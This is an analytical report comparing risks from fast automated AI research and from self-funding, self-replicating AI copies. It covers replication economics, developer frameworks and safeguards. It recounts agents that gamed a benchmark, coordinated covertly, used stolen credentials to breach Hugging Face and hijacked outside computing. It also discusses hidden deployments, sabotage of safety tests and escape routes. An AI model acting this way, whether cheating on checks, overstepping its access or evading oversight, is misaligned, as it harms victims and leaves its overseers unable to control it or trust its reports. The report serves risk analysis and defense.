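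Replication may still be affordable. Rents are high partly because customers expect to make money from the processors, and a sufficiently capable copy might make money from them too. At Nebius's October price, a copy would have to earn $980 a day to match the 30-day saving time in the example. A skilled programmer can earn that much, but clients might not pay a copy the same rate when they could hire an AI system from a legitimate company.

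### What ends the growth

Because most of the copy's income goes on rent, a small loss of income greatly slows its growth. In the original example, if earnings fall by a fifth, from $500 to $400 a day, the surplus falls from $116 to $16, and saving for another copy takes 218 days. At $384 a day, growth stops, and below that the copy can survive only until its savings run out.

Fraud checks can reduce the copy's income and raise the cost of starting new copies. If payment companies freeze a quarter of its income, it receives $375 a day, $9 less than its rent. If providers reject half of its attempts to start a new copy after it has spent the start-up money, the average cost of each new copy doubles to $6,960, which takes 60 days to save. If the population would otherwise double every 30 days, closing the accounts of half the copies in each 30-day period is enough to hold it steady.

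Competition could end the growth even if nobody noticed the copies. If a legitimate company ran the same model on a server that also cost $384 a day and accepted a 5% margin, it would charge about $403 for the work that had earned the copy $500. At that price, the copy would keep $19 a day after paying for its server and would need about six months to save for a successor. The company might also have a cheaper long-term server contract, a reputation and a legal identity.

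Prices for AI work also fall as better models appear. If the price of the copy's work fell thirteenfold a year, as quickly as the costs that Emberson and Roodman measured, a service that sold for $500 a day would sell for about $38 a day one year later. The copy could offset part of the fall by adopting more efficient software, but it would have to keep adapting to stay in business, as well as to avoid being shut down.

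Crime could loosen these limits. A copy that runs on a stolen account doesn't pay for its computing power, and one that makes its money through fraud doesn't have to undercut legitimate companies. But crime also creates victims, who give banks, cloud providers and the police a reason to look for the copies. It may be easier to stop copies from spending the proceeds on computing power than to stop the crimes. Even so, a provider that checks only its largest customers could miss many small ones that each rent a single server.

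### Surviving is easier than causing a catastrophe

A copy that pays its rent has escaped its developer's control, but it has not necessarily gained much power. The 4,096 copies in the example would earn about $750 million a year. If they made the money by fraud, they would seriously harm their victims and damage trust in online business, but this would be far from a catastrophe that affects a tenth of the world's population.

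To cause large-scale harm, the copies would also need to be able to do something like disable vital infrastructure, help make a biological weapon or gain influence over a government. Each of these requires abilities beyond those needed to run a small business. A single copy with such abilities could be more dangerous than 4,000 copies without them.

But money would make some of these routes easier. If the 4,096 copies stopped expanding, they would have about $475,000 a day left after rent, which they could use to hire people or buy equipment. The developer also can't correct a copy on somebody else's server, so a fault that does little harm in one week may do a great deal if the copy survives for several years.

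In the example, rent takes 77% of the copies' income. The remaining 23% has to cover both new copies and research to improve themselves, so any money they spend on research slows their growth. A system that matches the best models when it escapes may soon fall behind, because the leading developers use far more hardware to build better ones. Some of those newer models will also help banks and cloud companies detect fraud.

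### Threat or benchmark?

Some researchers consider autonomous replication one of the most serious dangers from AI, mainly because they worry that people could not reverse it. If a model with published weights could support itself and adapt, someone could download the file and start it again even after every known copy had been shut down. Shutting down the internet to stop it would disrupt the supply of food and other essentials. These researchers also expect a form of natural selection. Copies that avoid shutdown leave more successors, so later generations could become better at surviving even if the first ones had no strong tendency to preserve themselves.

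Selection requires differences between copies. A population that could only make exact duplicates would not evolve, and selection would only favour the copies in the luckiest locations. But copies could have different instructions and tools, and fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a new model, so selection might work quickly on a population that could alter itself.

Other researchers doubt that systems of roughly human ability could become a major threat in this way. Such systems would operate on the fringes of society and constantly face attempts to shut them down. To remain relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the models at leading companies, with a small fraction of the computing power. If they spent enough money to matter, they would also attract police attention. The same researchers worry more about the millions of copies that people will deploy deliberately, some of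 them on sensitive work such as AI research. A misaligned system in one of those jobs has access to important institutions from the start, and someone else pays its running costs.

On this view, replication was a convenient benchmark before people began to treat it as a threat in itself. It is a concrete task, and a system that can complete it probably has much of the general autonomy needed for other dangerous activities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute evaluates self-replication as a precursor to systems evading human control. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks also listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

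Replication is an imperfect benchmark because the result also depends on the world outside the model. A system that could work independently inside a company for months might fail because a bank asks for a passport. A fairly weak system might succeed because its operator left a cloud account open. Evaluators should therefore measure general autonomy by the steps a system can complete. To estimate the threat, they should also consider the rental prices, identity checks and competitors it would face.

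The economic limits support the sceptics' case for models of about human ability, but that case weakens as models improve. The sceptics accept that a superintelligent system that could replicate would be extremely dangerous, since it might be able to earn income, improve itself and avoid detection at the same time. The two sides disagree mainly about whether replicating systems could improve faster than the defences against them. There is no direct evidence on this, because no population of such systems has had to survive for long.

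### People may spread a model first

A model does not have to complete every step of rogue replication alone. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that agents that replicate on their own initiative face additional barriers compared with those that people release on purpose. Criminals already use self-spreading malware, and the models in the paper's successful tests were all publicly available. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two similar routes to "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might deploy an agent intending it to persist, or an ordinary service agent might escape and become unstoppable.

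A human partner can remove many of the obstacles by opening the accounts, passing the identity checks and providing the first server. The partner can also cover losses. At a rent of $3 per processor-hour, the copy in the example loses $76 a day and would fail alone, but a supporter could keep it running for about $2,300 a month. People could therefore begin deliberately spreading copies well before any model can support itself.

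Autonomous replication could also begin as ordinary business. A company that sells an AI agent's work has a reason to let the agent rent more servers when demand rises, start more copies of itself and learn from its results. The company would remain legally responsible and could still shut the copies down, so this would not yet be autonomous replication. But the agent would already do most of the tasks that replication requires, and there might be no obvious point at which the company or a regulator would decide that it had gone too far. Such companies would also compete for clients and scarce processors, which would make it harder for an independent copy to pay for its servers.

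## How do the two risk profiles compare, and what if one system has both abilities?

Most differences between the two risk profiles follow from who controls the hardware.

| | Fast human-level researcher | Resource-acquiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware? | The operator | Cloud providers or victims of theft, and sometimes the operator |
| What sets the pace? | Experiments, training runs and the returns to research effort | Income, rents, identity checks and competition |
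| What must go wrong first? | People misuse the research or rely on flawed work | The system obtains something its operator did not provide, or a person releases it |
| Who can see it? | Mainly the developer's staff and monitoring software | Cloud providers, banks, payment companies and victims |
| What are the warning signs? | A growing review backlog, staff who no longer understand the work, sudden jumps in progress | Unexplained processor use, new accounts, unusual payments or network traffic |
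| Can anyone switch it off? | The operator can, if it notices the problem and is willing to act | Once copies run elsewhere, each provider can stop only its own |
| How quickly does harm grow? | Slowly at first, then perhaps much faster if research accelerates | Quickly at first, until prices, demand or enforcement slow it |

### Control, visibility and growth

An operator can stop a fast AI researcher with one decision, whereas stopping a resource-acquiring system may take hundreds of decisions by cloud providers and banks in different countries. If a provider misses one server, the system may be able to spread again from it.

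The operator's control helps only if someone uses it in time, because switching a system off does not undo damage it has already done. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. Monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Over the whole incident, about 2.8 hours, a thousand copies of an AI researcher working at ten times human pace would do about 28,000 hours of human work, or 14 years' work for one person.

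Few people are in a position to notice a problem with a fast AI researcher. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewing an incident with 5,000 flags would take years at this rate, although a company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

More organisations could notice a resource-acquiring system, but each would see only part of what it was doing. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 interviews with security and AI specialists, notes that the cloud companies with the most useful data are not the ones currently looking for dangerous AI behaviour. It adds that an agent may not need its own copy of the weights, because it could pay a company for access to a model, and some providers let customers use a false name. There would then be no stolen weights to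 find, but all of the agent's reasoning would pass through a few providers, any of which could cut it off.

The two kinds of system could also grow at very different rates. The self-funding system in the earlier example doubles its number of copies every 30 days. In Chan and colleagues' calculation for automated research, software efficiency takes about 15 months to start doubling faster than once a month. By then, one self-funding copy would have become about 33,000, and the size of the market would probably be slowing their growth just as research was speeding up.

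Both growth rates rest on favourable assumptions, and neither measures harm directly. More efficient software harms nobody until someone uses it, but even a single AI copy that funds itself through fraud harms people from the start.

### Four combinations of abilities

Systems with **neither ability** can still do damage when people give them broad permissions. *Signals in the Noise* reports that in December 2025, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent did not need unusual speed or outside resources because it already had access to an important system. People can usually end this kind of harm by withdrawing the agent's permissions and repairing the system.

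A system with **fast research only** has to cause harm through something that people or other machines use, such as a new model, a weapon design or a false safety result. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* argues that sabotage is already a major threat at roughly human level, before systems become superintelligent. Such a system could rig a safety test without any money. But someone still has to deploy the model, build the weapon or believe the test result, and each of these steps is a chance to stop the harm. That chance is smaller if the operator has automated those steps too.

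A system with **resource acquisition only** can survive against its operator's wishes, but it is too weak a researcher to improve itself quickly. It might run small frauds for years or pay people to do what it cannot. When a developer publishes a better model, the system could also download it and run it with the same money and accounts. But the new model might behave quite differently and might not continue its predecessor's activities.

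A system with both abilities can use each to overcome the limits on the other. The copy in the earlier example earns $500 a day and pays $384 to rent eight processors at $2 an hour each. If it discovers how to do the same work on four processors, its rent falls to $192, and it keeps $308 a day instead of $116. Starting another copy then costs half as much, $1,740, which it can save in about six days instead of 30. If rent rose to $4.50 an hour per processor, the original copy would lose $364 a day, but the improved one would make $68.

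This advantage would disappear once competitors found the same method and cut their prices. A system that kept its discovery secret might profit for longer. It could spend the profits on experiments its original operator would have refused to allow, and the operator could no longer end the research by cutting off its processors.

A system could also combine the two abilities without leaving the developer's data centre. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might create an unauthorised deployment on the developer's servers and expand it there. Such a deployment would have better hardware than it could easily rent, and the developer would pay for its electricity. The developer could still switch it off, but would have to find the right machines or be willing to shut down all of them.

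### How one ability could lead to the other

A fast AI researcher could help build a system that acquires resources, even if it could not acquire any itself. The developer might ask for this, since customers want agents that can run a business. A misaligned researcher could also secretly train the necessary skills into its successor.

Small improvements in reliability would make a system much more likely to succeed at acquiring resources, because doing so takes many steps. Suppose a system has to complete ten steps in a row to set up a copy that pays for itself. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes all ten 11% of the time. If research raises the success rate to 95% per step, the system completes all ten 60% of the time.

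Some steps depend on the outside world, and faster research may not improve them much. If one of the ten steps is an identity check that the system passes only 20% of the time, its overall success rate falls from 60% to about 13%. But if the system can keep trying, 20 independent attempts would give it a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts may not be independent, for example if a provider rejects every application of a certain kind. Repeated attempts would also make the system easier to notice.

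A resource-acquiring system could try to become a strong researcher by buying computing power. If the 4,096 copies in the earlier example stopped expanding, they could use their daily surplus of $475,000 to rent about 9,900 more H100s at $2 an hour. NormalCorp, the imaginary future AI developer described earlier, has 10 million H100s, about a thousand times as many. At roughly human ability, then, buying enough computing power for frontier research looks much harder than using frontier research to build a system that can acquire resources.

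Theft could be a quicker way to combine the two abilities, because neither system would have to develop a new one. Someone could steal the weights of a fast researcher and give them to a resource-acquiring system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists the copying of model weights by a rogue person or AI among the main dangers of models that companies use internally. The resource-acquiring system would still need processors to run the stolen model, so it would run far fewer copies than the developer could.

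### Resources a system never has to seize

An operator may give a research system the resources and authority that another system would have to steal. Pistillo and colleagues call this *Handoff*. People give AI agents the work of doing research, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next.

As Amdahl's law implies, human decisions cause a larger share of the delay as everything else speeds up. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing that wait could cut sessions to as little as a fifth of their current length. A company that expects an early lead to become permanent has a strong reason to remove the wait before its rivals do.

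Authority over research also gives an agent control over resources. An agent that decides which experiments to run needs processors to run them on, and one that approves training runs controls some of the company's largest expenses. If NormalCorp let its agents freely allocate just 1% of its processors, the agents would control 100,000 of them, three times as many as are rented by the 4,096 self-funding copies. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could use processors allocated this way to improve its own hacking skills, which would help it get around the company's safeguards.

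These agents have not acquired resources by the definition used here, because the operator gave them the resources they use. A test of whether a model can earn money or rent a server would miss this danger, and the operator might not notice it either. *Signals in the Noise* found that people review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

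Handoff was still incomplete in November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues found that it was least advanced in decision-making, where people still set the overall direction of research and approved the most consequential steps. An operator can also take back authority it has given away, although this becomes harder if its staff no longer understand the research well enough to run it.

### The Hugging Face incident

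In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified vulnerability to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work in isolation. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three investigators produced after six days at OpenAI.

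The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified vulnerability cannot reveal the flag. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a software store they all used. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to the others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

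About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They used login credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet, exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and gained access to private data. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this was outside their task.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

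METR's conclusion about motive relies on the agents' messages and written reasoning. There was far too much of this for three people to read, so they had other AI agents do much of the analysis, and those agents made errors and sometimes interpreted the material too charitably. Still, the apparent motive fits the original agents' behaviour well. They strongly tended to seek a passing score by forbidden means, and took whatever seemed likely to help. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

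Several features of the incident fit the profile of a fast researcher. OpenAI provided the processors and decided how long each agent could run. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. The agents also ran under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

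The early warning signs also appeared inside OpenAI. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the software store, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the store and deleted an earlier set of messages, then allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

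Other features fit the profile of a resource-acquiring system. The agents obtained internet access, credentials and one another's labour, none of which OpenAI had meant them to have. They also took over a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it to prepare the attack. As with other thefts of resources, a victim was able to notice. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

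But the agents did not become independent of their operator. Early on 12 July, a large share of their runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators, and the attack faded. METR does not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, but OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure over the following week. A system that paid for its own servers could have carried on even if OpenAI had ended its runs.

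The incident also lacked the main danger of fast AI research, because the agents were not building better AI. They organised themselves much like a research team, but to study how to cheat on a test. The incident is therefore evidence about how agents may cooperate and take resources, but provides very little evidence about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

### Which ability would matter first?

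Research systems may cause trouble first, partly because developers already want to use them. A company only has to decide that its agents are useful enough to trust, whereas a self-funding system has to get past many outside organisations that don't want to help it. *Signals in the Noise* also describes a trusted system inside an institution as a nearer danger than one that escapes and gathers resources, because trust requires no ability that AI systems don't already have. But a trusted system can cause harm without being fast or good at research, as the Amazon outage showed, so the paper's argument is stronger evidence about misplaced trust than about research speed.

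In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) also expected the greatest danger to begin inside an AI company. Ajeya Cotra was one of METR's investigators but wrote the post in a personal capacity. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside a developer. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work. She considered the July incident more than halfway to an AI takeover of this kind.

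Readers questioned how the later steps would work. One listed several ways AI might seize power, including robots and biological weapons, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's forecast covered only the hidden deployment, with the takeover coming later. A third suggested that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. If so, the incident is weaker evidence that agents would work to keep a hidden deployment running after their task was over.

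Resource acquisition may matter first because it has already caused harm. In July 2026, agents took over outside computing resources and broke into another company. METR's later study of Anthropic found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Acquiring resources may also require less skill than advancing a whole field of research. A criminal partner could help a published model with the hardest steps, and only one of many attempts has to succeed.

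These arguments are partly about different sizes of harm. Resource acquisition is more likely to cause small incidents in the near term, since an agent can cause one with a single stolen password. A catastrophe requires much more, and a research system inside a leading developer would start with the best models and an enormous supply of processors. For a system of about human ability, starting there seems a shorter route to catastrophe than building up the same resources from outside. The balance could shift if developers tightly controlled their own research systems while published models kept improving, because anyone could then run a capable researcher outside those controls.

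## What thresholds and safeguards apply to each kind of risk?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Each framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The first versions, from 2023 and 2024, all included thresholds that covered a model able to acquire resources and copy itself. The companies have since dropped or downgraded those thresholds and made their thresholds for automated AI research more detailed.

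| | Acquiring resources and replicating | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: trigger for stronger safeguards; 2024: checkpoint for further tests; 2026: no separate threshold | 2024: first threshold; 2025: two levels; 2026: one threshold with two ways to cross it |
| OpenAI | 2023: part of "model autonomy"; 2025: research category without thresholds | 2023: part of "model autonomy"; 2025: tracked category with High and Critical levels |
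| Google DeepMind | 2024: "Autonomy level 1"; 2025: removed | 2024: two levels; 2025: two revised levels |

### Why the replication thresholds disappeared

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company changed its threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. Its first policy, in September 2023, made this ability a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while Anthropic learned more about the threats. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that the ability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of security and deployment controls, at the level it had chosen. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

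*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the 2024 revision for containing almost nothing on replication. The 2023 policy aimed at containment, which covers both a model copying out its own weights and a thief stealing them, while the 2024 policy covered only security.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained these thresholds.

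The July 2026 version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The last applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A misaligned AI researcher inside a leading company could easily fit that description. Nobody relies on a mediocre AI programmer that pays for its own servers, so it would not meet the last threshold and might never cross any of the others.

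OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, put both dangers in one category, "model autonomy", but the April 2025 version separated them. The updated *Preparedness Framework* makes AI self-improvement one of three Tracked Categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Autonomous replication became a Research Category, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

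Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considers OpenAI's approach doomed, especially for autonomous replication, because it defends only against actions that someone can describe in detail. OpenAI still tracks part of the danger, since its cybersecurity category covers a model that takes resources by hacking, but not one that pays for its computing through ordinary freelance work.

Google DeepMind made the clearest shift in focus from models that support themselves outside the company to models that evade control inside it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 included "Autonomy level 1", for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to keep extra copies running on rented hardware. The second version, in February 2025, removed that level and added levels for *instrumental reasoning* that could let a model secretly undermine human control. The third version,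 in September 2025, has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that could automate, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. It also extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments.

### How much acceleration is too much?

OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the second condition. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too permissive, since Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. It also objects that OpenAI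 has not defined a "generational improvement" and itself judges whether the threshold has been met. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. That would be easier to verify, but somebody would have to build and validate tasks that take skilled people two months.

Leaving the decision to the company can also cause disputes after an incident. Following the attack on Hugging Face, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models may already have crossed one of the company's internal limits (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*).

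Anthropic's wording is more exact. The company considers the automated-research threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. It has these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
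- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
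- Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. If λ = ¾, meaning that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, twice the research labour gives only about 1.7 times the rate of progress.

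The second condition, which requires two comparisons, covers cases in which other sources of progress slow down. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, and slower hardware growth would now cut this to 5. If AI brings the rate back up to 10, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the hardware slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The company revised the wording in July 2026 to settle this point, and admits that the onset of recursive self-improvement has proven difficult to define.

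Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can act before faster progress shows up in test results, which lag behind the research that produced them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

### What crossing Anthropic's threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but the policy lists measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do. It will run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It will also test Claude's tendencies systematically, partly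 by examining the model's internal workings, and publish the findings with outside review.

Anthropic also plans for its own testers to become better at finding *jailbreaks*, ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a version of this goal in October 2026, using an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters. Automated research triggers this measure, but the measure protects against misuse by customers and does little about a research model that trains its successor badly.

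Alongside these plans, the policy makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, not even a team backed by a leading state or an employee with full access, up to the chief executive. It should also show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Because AI may have produced much of the evidence by then, the developer should consider whether the models have manipulated it. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

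Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If some competitors will soon have such a model, but it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither situation is likely to arise often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company seldom has strong evidence about every rival's safeguards.

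The company set these conditions because it believes that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

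### The bare minimum

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* starts from this red line, notes that nobody had specified what meaningful approval involves, and makes four recommendations that take effect at two thresholds.

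Once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, three recommendations apply:

1. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and of how they establish that the systems are safe.
2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks.

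The fourth recommendation applies when AI becomes able to improve rapidly and autonomously to the point of having catastrophic capabilities. By then, security should be strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software.

A company could reach the lower threshold well before its progress doubled, so the first three measures could start earlier than Anthropic's. The recommendation on computing power also addresses one form of resource acquisition, agents using their operator's processors without permission. However, both thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "feasible", so companies could disagree about when they had reached them.

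### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It puts both dangers under one heading, *loss of control*, and lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible sources. Developers that sign the code must assess and reduce this risk for their most capable models. They must protect each model's weights, including from the model itself, and must report within five days a serious security breach in which weights leave the company.

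The code's duties cover a model's whole life, including development, but it is less clear how they apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research and never puts on the EU market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

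The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must involve certain conduct, such as a model evading its developer's control or stealing without meaningful human oversight. The 4,096 self-funding copies in the earlier example would earn about $750 million a year. Even if they made all of that money by fraud, and a court treated a year of fraud as one incident, the losses might not reach $1 billion.

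Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

Neither the code nor these two state laws caps the speed of AI research or requires a person to approve each research decision. They place their duties on AI developers and don't require cloud providers or payment companies to look for self-funding AI systems that use their services.

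### Safeguards for fast researchers

Checks before a public release come too late for a model that does its most important work inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Amodei went further on 30 November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. He proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks before they train a leading model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

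**Weight security** stops a thief from getting the AI researcher and the lead it could provide. One method is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and only 5 gigabytes can leave each day, copying it out takes 200 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit slows down a model that tries to copy itself, so it helps against both kinds of risk. Anthropic has set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Weight security doesn't help if the operator misuses the model.

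**Outside visibility** partly addresses that problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment staff have. Reviewers with such access can publicly disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

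Confidential evidence limits what the public can learn from an outside review. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

**Human approval** works best at a few points where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model is rewarded for, or letting a new model work on its successor. Requiring approval for every change would run into the review backlog described earlier. Approval is also of little use if the person deciding can't understand the evidence, which is why *Bare Minimum Mitigations* makes understanding the subject of its first recommendation.

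**Limits on pace** give the other safeguards time to work. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

A fixed wait affects fast feedback loops most. A 14-day wait makes each cycle about 16% longer if a new generation takes 90 days to train, but almost 90% longer if it takes 16 days, roughly the length of the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Even if training were instant, the company could complete at most 26 cycles a year. But the wait might have less effect if researchers could make most of their gains by improving the tools around an existing model.

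### Safeguards for resource-acquiring systems

Once a copy of an AI system is running outside its developer's control, the developer's internal rules no longer constrain it, so safeguards have to come from the companies that sell it computing power, pay it and transfer its money.

**Customer checks** are the cheapest safeguard to start with, because banks already have to identify their customers. A cloud provider could ask for a verified person or company behind each account, even when an AI agent rents the computing power. To catch a system that spreads its copies over many small accounts, providers would also need to look for accounts that share payment cards, identity documents or patterns of use. A human partner could still pass the check for the system, but investigators would then have a person to look for.

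Companies outside AI development may not be looking for this danger. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including the top 100 by market value. Almost none acknowledged the risk of dangerous AI capabilities, a category that includes self-proliferation. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public, so this is only indirect evidence about what cloud providers and banks do.

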